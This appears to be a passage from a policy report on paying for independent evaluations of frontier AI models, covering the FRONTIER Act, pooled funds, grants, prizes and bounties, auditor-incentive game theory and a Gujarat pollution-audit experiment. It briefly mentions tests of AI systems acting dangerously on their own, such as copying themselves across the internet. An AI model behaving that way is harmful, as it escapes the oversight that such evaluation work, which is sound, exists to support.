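LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. That month the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, is now reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills lapse when a Congress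 ends, so unless this one passes within weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual audits of this kind. The original FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new audit duties on developers and could displace the Illinois audits before they begin. The revision that Trahan outlined on 19 November would override only weaker state laws.

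California's registry and standards don't by themselves oblige anyone to hire an evaluator. Governor Gavin Newsom also assembled a group of experts to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit. The group is due to report in November. The White House accord has no legal force. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

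### Why compliance may not buy discoveries

Unlike convening, a legal duty to hire evaluators would get them paid for their time, though probably mostly for routine checks. Under the US House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the annual auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published plan. An auditor can do this properly and still miss a dangerous capability that nobody thought to put in the plan. The developer also chooses the auditor and may pay it, and a company that needs an audit every year will usually want one that is quick, cheap and unsurprising.

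Californian legislators have heard arguments on both sides. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy the law. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Bauer-Kahan and O'Shaughnessy can both be right, since a strict law can raise the minimum without giving anyone a reason to exceed it.

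The FRONTIER Act's definitions could also miss some dangerous models. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. A model that helped criminals attack a series of small hospitals might never meet that definition. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may eventually produce dangerous models with less computing power.

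The bill's rules for IVOs are better than its rules for auditors. An applicant would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology. Once licensed, an IVO would lose its licence if the safeguards on a model it had verified turned out to be inadequate, unless it had already reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give it a reason to look beyond its checklist. But the threat of losing its licence works only if somebody finds what the IVO missed, preferably before an attacker does. Evaluators who search without a developer's commission could do this, but nobody would be required to pay them.

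In the short run, compliance work could reduce the number of discoveries. The people qualified to staff an IVO are largely those who could run an unusual search, and an IVO paid by the largest AI companies could easily outbid a non-profit for them. An official who supports compulsory audits may therefore need to spend more on discovery, at least until universities train more evaluators.

Governments can also create demand for verification through courts, insurers and their own purchasing. Hadfield and Freedman point to an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a developer that underwent IVO verification took reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and public bodies could refuse to buy from unverified ones. These measures give developers a reason to want a certificate, but not to want the evaluator to find anything.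 The Ohio rule would also make it harder for victims to win in court if an IVO had been careless.

### Charging developers without letting them choose

In July 2025 Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers should pay for evaluations but stop choosing the evaluators. Their plan is for a pooled fund, a common pot from which a neutral body selects and pays evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital spending at between $19bn and $100bn, which gives contributions of

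0.0005 × $19bn = $9.5m and 0.0005 × $100bn = $50m

This is roughly what large American listed companies pay their financial auditors. If five companies paid this much each year, the fund would collect between about $48m and $250m. Even the lower figure is nearly five times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the first money for a fund. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competition authorities may object when rivals pool resources. The fund would move evaluators to a different company after a set period, and there would be a protected channel for reporting interference.

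Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. The estimate uses the companies' total capital spending, some of which has nothing to do with developing AI models, so a charge on the relevant part would raise less. A developer that rents its computers records most of the cost as a running expense and would pay very little. The FRONTIER Act measures spending better because it counts AI development, training, security and evaluation, whether they are recorded as capital or running expenses. But at the same rate, a company that spent $10bn on this measure over three years would owe only $5m in total, so the rate would probably have to rise.

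A voluntary fund also has a spillover problem. A developer that did not contribute could still read the findings and would benefit from any increase in public confidence, while its rivals paid. The state could solve this by making contributions compulsory, which needs a law but very little public money.

Whether a fund produces discoveries depends on who decides what evaluators investigate. A fund that only assigns a neutral evaluator to each company's required assessment removes a conflict of interest but still pays for the same routine checks. It could instead reserve part of its money for searches that no member had requested, including repeated laboratory trials and tests of open-weight models. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to have a track record. That protects quality but would put newcomers at a disadvantage, so a fund would need some small grants that require no track record.

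The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with a similar purpose. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, help new auditing firms enter the market, and assign auditors to companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal with Nicholas Garcia, fears that AI audits will repeat the mistakes of the bond market before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

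Neutral assignment would stop developers from shopping among auditors. But with an opt-in fee, they could still choose not to be audited through the clearinghouse, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. The government could give developers more reason to participate by requiring it for public contracts. Garcia and Siegel Singh also favour relying on private auditors partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and the order that stopped the Commerce Department's testing centre from publishing shows how quickly an administration can change what such a body does.

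Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But the phrase CNBC attributes to the company, "pooled or government sources", isn't an offer to pay, because it covers taxpayers paying the bill as well as developers sharing it.

### Whether the public should have to prove danger

Some opponents of public funding object on principle that a subsidy relieves companies of a cost they caused, since building a dangerous system creates the need to test it. They also object to leaving the public to prove that a technology is dangerous. If experts seriously disagree about whether it could kill very large numbers of people, its makers should arguably have to show that it is safe before continuing.

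The FRONTIER Act illustrates the second complaint. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model and the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. Keeping a model suspended would therefore depend largely on whether evaluators had found enough evidence in time.

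The complaint about cost is about where the money comes from, and a levy on developers largely resolves it. The state can choose the searches and charge developers for them afterwards, as it does with some other inspections. A levy won't reach every developer, because a company abroad may refuse to pay and the company that released an old open-weight model may no longer exist. People can still misuse those developers' models, and general taxation is the obvious way to pay for searching them.

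The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer, and it may well be right about what the law should eventually require. But outside evaluators would still need to check developers' claims. A developer that had to prove its model safe would present tests in which the model did nothing alarming, and somebody would have to judge how thoroughly the developer had searched for dangerous capabilities. Medicines regulators put the burden of proof on manufacturers and still employ many scientists to examine the evidence. Independent discoveries could also help persuade a legislature to adopt the stricter rule, since it is easier to legislate about an attack that has been demonstrated than about a hypothetical one.

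Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by giving an appearance of accountability. Publicly funded reports that change nothing might do the same. This objection is therefore strongest against a subsidy whose findings carry no consequences. Before paying, an official should be able to say who would have to act on a bad result, and under what power.

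### When other countries benefit

Under a national levy or grant, foreign beneficiaries still pay nothing. When AISI tests an American model, a bank in Brazil can use the published result as easily as one in Birmingham. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* how states are tempted to rely on one another's safety spending, which leaves the total too low. A minister may reasonably ask why British taxpayers should fund warnings that other countries use for free.

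A state can still gain from funding a search alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources, and enough at stake, to provide a public good whatever others do. In the invented example, a subsidy of £1.4m buys a search with an expected value to society of £6m. A state whose own residents received about 23% of that value would break even, and a country with a large banking sector might come close for some cyber findings. International cooperation is most useful when no state would pay alone but several would gain by sharing the cost. If five countries each received 5% of the value, for example, together they would come out slightly ahead.

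Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of state institutes in November 2024. Its members have since tested models together. They could also divide the testing of dangerous capabilities among themselves. One institute might specialise in biology, for example, and receive another's cyber results in return. Each would contribute in kind, which is easier to arrange than a common budget. This arrangement would work only if the institutes trusted one another's methods, and joint tests are a good way to build that trust.

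The network could also discourage free-riding by restricting access to confidential findings. Economists would call these findings a club good, because members can share them without using them up and can keep outsiders from having them. Institutes could send their full methods only to governments that contributed money, staff or tests. They already have reason to restrict those methods because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, sharing advances in safety can also spread dangerous capabilities. Warnings and defensive advice should go to everyone, because criminals can hijack a computer in a country that didn't contribute and use it to attack a country that did.

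Nearly 30 countries have also supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. The statement doesn't fund any evaluations, but AI companies want customers in the countries that support it. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to bring the largest companies into line. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that a country could admit an AI system to its market only after an IVO licensed somewhere in a trusted network has verified it. Even a country without an institute could then require testing, at the developer's expense.

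O'Shaughnessy expects an international framework to be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. He is probably right, because most of the leading developers are American. A market rule of this kind would also produce mainly the same routine checks as national compliance laws. The countries behind the statement would have to share the cost of new searches. Each could start by naming one search that it will pay for and whose results it will share.

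## Choosing the form of payment and protecting independence

Whoever funds a search for dangerous capabilities has to decide what to pay the evaluator for. An evaluator paid for its time may waste it, and one paid for findings has a reason to exaggerate them. The choice also affects whether readers believe the result, since they will want to know what the evaluator stood to gain from it.

### What each form of payment rewards

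| Form | What earns the money | Usual fault | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A convincing plan | The evaluator may do less than it planned | Open questions, including searches likely to find nothing |
| Contract | Work that meets a specification | Nobody looks beyond the specification | Repeating a known test on a new model |
| Retainer | Being available when called | The state pays for quiet months | Urgent tests |
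| Bounty | Each item that meets published criteria | Many small items and few difficult ones | New test tasks, and faults that are cheap to find |
| Prize | Being first to a result | Exaggeration, and nothing for a null result | Results that a second team can easily confirm |

Retainers get little attention, but a government needs a team already under contract if it wants an answer within the 30 days of early access that the American executive order allows. An ordinary funding competition takes longer. HMGCC (2024), which develops technology for Britain's national security work, invited organisations to study whether AI could act as a penetration tester, attacking a network with its owner's permission. It offered up to £60,000 for each strand of the work and covered time, materials and overheads. Those terms are sensible for a small evaluator, but applications stayed open for five weeks and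 the work was to take another 12.

### The grant and the prize in the invented example

In the invented example, an upfront grant of £1.4m covers the evaluator's expected loss on a £2m search. A prize of £7m, paid only on a finding, does the same. With a 20% chance of a finding that is already worth £3m to the evaluator, the search breaks even:

0.2 × (£3m + £7m) = £2m

If the finding has to stay secret, it is worth only £1m to the evaluator, so the grant rises to £1.8m and the prize to £9m:

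0.2 × (£1m + £9m) = £2m

The state expects to spend the same on either form, since it pays the prize only one time in five. But an evaluator working for the prize has a four-in-five chance of not being paid.

| Support | Evaluator's result with a finding | Evaluator's result without one | State's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of £1.4m | Gains £2.4m | Loses £0.6m | £1.4m |
| Prize of £7m | Gains £8m | Loses £2m | £1.4m |
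| Grant of £1.8m, with secrecy | Gains £0.8m | Loses £0.2m | £1.8m |
| Prize of £9m, with secrecy | Gains £8m | Loses £2m | £1.8m |

An evaluator that relied on the prize and ran five independent searches would have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing and losing £10m. Few non-profits could survive that loss. Competition makes the prize even riskier. If two evaluators enter and are equally likely to be first, each wins 18% of the time, and the prize would have to rise to about £8.1m for both to take part.

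The prize also gives the evaluator a stronger incentive to overstate danger. Suppose its result is ambiguous. Under the grant, reporting a dangerous capability is worth £3m to it in fees, reputation and later grants. Under the prize, it is worth £10m, so the incentive to report one is more than three times as large.

The grant has the opposite weakness, because an evaluator can profit from it by doing nothing. An evaluator that takes the £1.4m and searches properly breaks even on average, while one that doesn't search keeps the full amount. So the grant induces a search only if the funder can verify that it took place, or if the evaluator cares about more than money. Most evaluators probably do, but an official shouldn't rely on it. The funder can remove most of the problem by paying in instalments against computing records and logs of the attempts. The main advantage of the prize is that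 it needs no such supervision. It also lets the state pay a newcomer whom no grant committee would have chosen.

Even so, a prize breaks the rule that pay must not depend on findings. The grant clauses proposed earlier include this rule, and OpenAI's contracts with its testers include a similar one. The rule lets readers trust a report without wondering whether the evaluator needed a particular result to pay its staff. It should take priority over the prize wherever a result requires judgement. An exception is defensible when one successful run can prove a capability, provided that a second team reproduces the run before the state pays and that the evaluator's salaries come from another source.

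Evaluators' pay can depend on how accurate they are without depending on what they find. The earlier check tests them on a model known to have the capability. The funder could add models known to lack it and pay a bonus for judging both kinds correctly, so that evaluators earn as much for correctly reporting that the capability is absent as that it is present.

### Bounties for tests and for faults

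The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), opened a bounty scheme on 5 November 2024, three weeks after inviting applications for separate research grants of up to £200,000. It wanted new tests of whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, for example by copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors; a better scaffold makes elicitation more thorough.

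Applicants first submitted a design. Those who reached the second stage, in which they built a test, received £2,000 for computing, and AISI made the full payment only if the finished work met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. It also offered to introduce applicants with similar ideas to each other.

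Despite its name, the scheme was closer to a contract than to a prize for discovering danger. Builders earned the same whether models later passed or failed the test, so the scheme followed the rule about findings. Builders carried some risk, because the £2,000 covered computing but not weeks of unpaid work. The institute tried to reduce this risk by giving feedback during the work and telling people early how likely they were to be paid.

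Interest was higher than the institute had expected, and it extended the first deadline by two weeks, to 14 December. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. Later that year the institute offered outsiders much larger sums as grants through the Challenge Fund. The number of applicants shows that people will design tests for a few thousand pounds, but it isn't evidence that the tests were good. An official who wants to copy the scheme should ask the institute how many tests it accepted and how many it still uses.

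Companies, by contrast, use bounties to buy findings. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, describes an OpenAI programme that pays up to $7,500 for safety faults in its products, such as a model that carries out harmful actions at scale. The company's older bounty for security flaws pays up to $100,000. Neither sum would fund the £2m search in the invented example. Such bounties suit faults that a skilled user might notice in a few evenings, but somebody else would have to fund the expensive searches.

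### When the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones

A careful evaluator and a careless one may both report that they found nothing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay evaluators when it can't tell the two apart. It uses evolutionary game theory, which models how a strategy spreads as people copy whoever is doing best. A revised version appeared in a journal under the same title (Bova et al., 2024). It calls the "private regulators" "auditors" and the "bounty incentives" "adversarial incentives", but the model is essentially the same, so the two papers don't count as independent results.

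The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' pay. Events follow this order:

1. Each auditor chooses its quality. A good auditor spends so much on tools and staff that it loses 1 unit before any government money, but in the main example it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor auditor breaks even and catches nobody.
2. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has, and decides whether to develop its AI safely.
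3. The companies race in pairs to bring a new capability to market. An unsafe company is faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

Auditing is useful where companies left alone would cut corners on safety, even though they would do better as a group if they were all careful. If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, a good auditor can lead companies to learn to behave safely, while under a poor one they learn to behave unsafely.

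The table shows what each auditor earns from companies that adjust their behaviour in this way, if the government's payment is 1.2 units.

| Rule for paying auditors | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | Gains 0.2 | Gains 1.2 |
| Pay only for catching unsafe companies | Loses 1 | Breaks even |
| Pay everyone, but take the money back from an auditor that missed unsafe behaviour | Gains 0.2 | Breaks even |

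Neither flat pay nor a bounty for catching unsafe companies allows a sustainable market in good auditing to form. Flat pay doesn't help good auditors compete, because poor auditors receive it too and have lower costs. Under a bounty, a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches no one and earns nothing. Auditors then learn to stop investing in quality, and companies go back to cutting corners.

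Bova and colleagues call the third rule a "vigilant incentive". It makes good auditing the better choice as long as the payment g satisfies

g > 1/(1 − d²)

where d is the poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If d is zero, anything above 1 unit is enough. If d is one half, the payment has to exceed about 1.33 units, because a poor auditor is then more likely to keep the money. The rule works less well in a market where companies behave unsafely whatever the auditor does. A good auditor there keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses money on average, so good auditing spreads slowly.

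Mixing payment rules is risky. Good auditing continued when a tenth of the government's money was paid as a bounty, but broke down when the share was a fifth. A reputation system that honours auditors mainly for catching companies can act as a hidden bounty. AI evaluators already work in something like this system, since a startling result brings them publicity and new donors.

The argument against bounties assumes that a company can avoid being caught by behaving well. That is reasonable when evaluators are checking safeguards and safety procedures. But a model may be able to break into networks however careful its developer was, so an evaluator who is good at finding this ability won't necessarily run out of things to find. The case against prizes for capability findings therefore rests more on false alarms and financial risk than on that assumption.

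The incentives had a weaker effect with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the most advanced part of the industry has even fewer. The "vigilant" rule also amounts to flat pay unless the government can monitor AI companies itself, because somebody has to notice what an auditor missed before the state can take its money back.

Taking money back from an evaluator would also require a fair definition of what the evaluator should have found. It could reasonably be held responsible for missing a capability that a second team finds in the same version of the AI model, with the same access and computing budget. An evaluator penalised only for misses would still have a reason to call everything dangerous, so a real scheme would have to penalise false alarms too. This problem does not arise in the theoretical model because its auditors never accuse a safe company.

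### The Gujarat experiment

There is good evidence from another field that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to choose and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

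The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real tests and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
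- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors in the comparison group reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

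The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, because too many readings still fell just below the limit.

Pollution had also fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It regularly threatened to close factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but was much gentler with minor violations. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison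 group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought those readings were genuine.

This was a large, well-designed experiment that measured the harm itself as well as the paperwork. It tested all the changes as one package, so it doesn't show which mattered most. However, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors might have learned to bribe the people checking them.

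### What carries over to AI evaluation

Central payment carries over best to AI evaluation because it works as well with three evaluators as with 40, and a pooled fund could provide it. A fixed fee that covers the real cost of the work also carries over well. An official should worry more about a low bid for a difficult search than a high one, because the cheapest way to produce a report is to skip the test.

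Random assignment works less well when there are few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only two organisations can run a serious test of biological risk, a developer will keep being assigned the same two, and each will want to stay on good terms with it. An official could still choose at random among qualified organisations with no obvious conflict of interest, and could add foreign institutes to the list. Assignment also can't make developers cooperate, and they usually face no penalty for refusing access to an unreleased model. Even in Gujarat, where factories risked a penalty, about 30% of those in the new system filed no audit, much the same as before.

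Back-checks need the most adaptation. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same equipment. For most dangerous capabilities there is no agreed measure, and two honest evaluators may get different scores because one is better at elicitation. A useful back-check would have to use the same saved version of the model, the same tools and the same computing budget, and compare records of individual attempts as well as the scores.

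A rate of 20% would also be too low. If a funder pays for ten evaluations a year and checks two at random, a false report has an 80% chance of going unchecked. A better policy would be to check every result that could decide whether a developer releases a model, and to sample the rest. The accuracy bonus is safest when the funder already knows the right answer, as it does with models chosen for that purpose.

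AI evaluations can also err in either direction. Gujarat's factories all wanted low pollution readings, but an AI developer may want a low score for misuse and a high one for impressive abilities. An evaluator may gain attention by reporting either an alarming result or that a famous model passed. Checks that looked only for concealed danger would miss results that overstate a model's dangers or abilities.

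More truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator already had the power to punish the worst factories. Better reports on AI may not have a similar effect if no one can delay or restrict a dangerous model.

### Who can put pressure on an evaluator

A developer can pressure an evaluator even without paying it. METR refused payment for its report on the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI couldn't threaten to withhold a fee. But OpenAI had the records that METR needed, and it can decide whether to invite METR back. Even a well-funded evaluator therefore needs access that doesn't depend on whether the developer liked its last report. Refusing fees also means that somebody else has to pay for work that benefits the developer.

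Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that donors are not safer payers than AI companies, even though they have no product to release. He maps links among AI companies, charities connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does most good) and the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, whose letter called for independent evaluators. Some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund these charities. The charities help to create evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, once advised OpenAI and later worked for a charitable funder. A METR board member who used to be its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an oil company inspector who had similar connections.

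Leicht makes a narrower complaint, which is probably more useful to an official. He says many leading evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for work for their sister organisations. He also recalls that Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved with the commercial evaluator Gray Swan. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

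METR addresses part of this criticism by refusing money from AI companies and their employees, and through its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Under the policy, staff are to write down any conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman expects others to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that his point is about the whole structure and how the public sees it, regardless of what any one person intends.

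He is right that evaluators can't simply declare themselves independent. But his map of connections doesn't show that any donor changed a report. The direction of any influence is also unclear, since a donor who owns AI shares may prefer reassuring results, while one who fears AI may prefer frightening ones. Former employees also have skills that evaluators badly need, and a ban on hiring them would make a small field smaller. In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved better when the factory no longer paid them. That suggests looking first at who can withhold the next payment, and only then at people's past employers.

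Leicht proposes that evaluators become more strictly commercial and less attached to a cause, while governments and civil society groups decide what to test. Separating testing from campaigning is a good idea, but making evaluators commercial would help only if their customers weren't mostly developers, as they often are today. A non-profit can also separate the two by leaving campaigning to others and refusing grants that pay for both. Evaluators could also extend METR's test from their staff to their major donors.

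State funding can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Ministers may dislike a finding that embarrasses an ally or delays a popular industry. CAISSI now reports informally to the White House. An evaluator funded mainly by government may learn which subjects to avoid without being told.

Every payer has its own interests, so an evaluator's independence is best protected by having several payers whose interests differ. A state grant could require the evaluator to get no more than half of its core income from any one source. Half is a rough judgement, and a new evaluator might need two or three years to meet the limit. Each report should also list the evaluator's largest payers and the share of its income each provides, even if none of them paid for that test. A reader could then see, for example, that a report criticising a company favoured by a government came from an evaluator that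 gets a tenth of its income from that government.

### Signs of failure and reasons to stop

Some signs of trouble are visible from outside, though each has an innocent explanation that the official should rule out first.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A test costs less than its staff and computing should | The evaluator is reusing an earlier test | Read the computing records and logs |
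| Scores often fall just short of a level that would force a developer to act | Developers hold back models that exceed it | Have a second team repeat some of the tests |
| Every report is alarming | Models are improving quickly | Supply a model known to lack the capability |
| No report is ever alarming | The models tested are weak | Supply a model known to have the capability |
| Nobody changes anything after a report | The findings were minor | Ask the recipients what they considered doing |

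An official should also look at how developers use the reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. If developers quote the reports mostly in advertisements and in court, public money may be paying for the developers' defence.

A year without incidents isn't a reason to stop funding evaluators. If evaluators deter careless behaviour, there will be few failures, and a government that cuts their funding for that reason may bring the failures back. A run of null results isn't a reason to stop either, if the tests still detect known capabilities. Bova et al recommend tracking detection rates over time, which is a much better measure than the number of dangerous findings.

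Support for a project should end when someone else would pay for it, which the official can check by asking the additionality questions again at each renewal. It should also end if the evaluator loses the access it needs and has no realistic prospect of regaining it, or if developers become legally obliged to pay for the same work on terms that protect the evaluator's independence. If an evaluator misses a known capability, the funder should give it a chance to fix its methods, then move the money elsewhere if it fails again. If an evaluator falsifies results, the funder is justified in ending support immediately.

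If most evaluators miss the same known capability, the state should suspend the tests for it and fund research into better ones. Firing all the evaluators won't help. Higher pay may not help either, because the methods needed to detect the capability may not exist yet.

The funder should write these conditions into the agreement at the start and name someone other than the responsible minister to apply them. Otherwise a minister who dislikes a report could end the grant and call it poor value. Except in cases of fraud, the evaluator should receive the 12 months' notice proposed earlier, and should use that time to finish its current reports and hand its tests to another institute.
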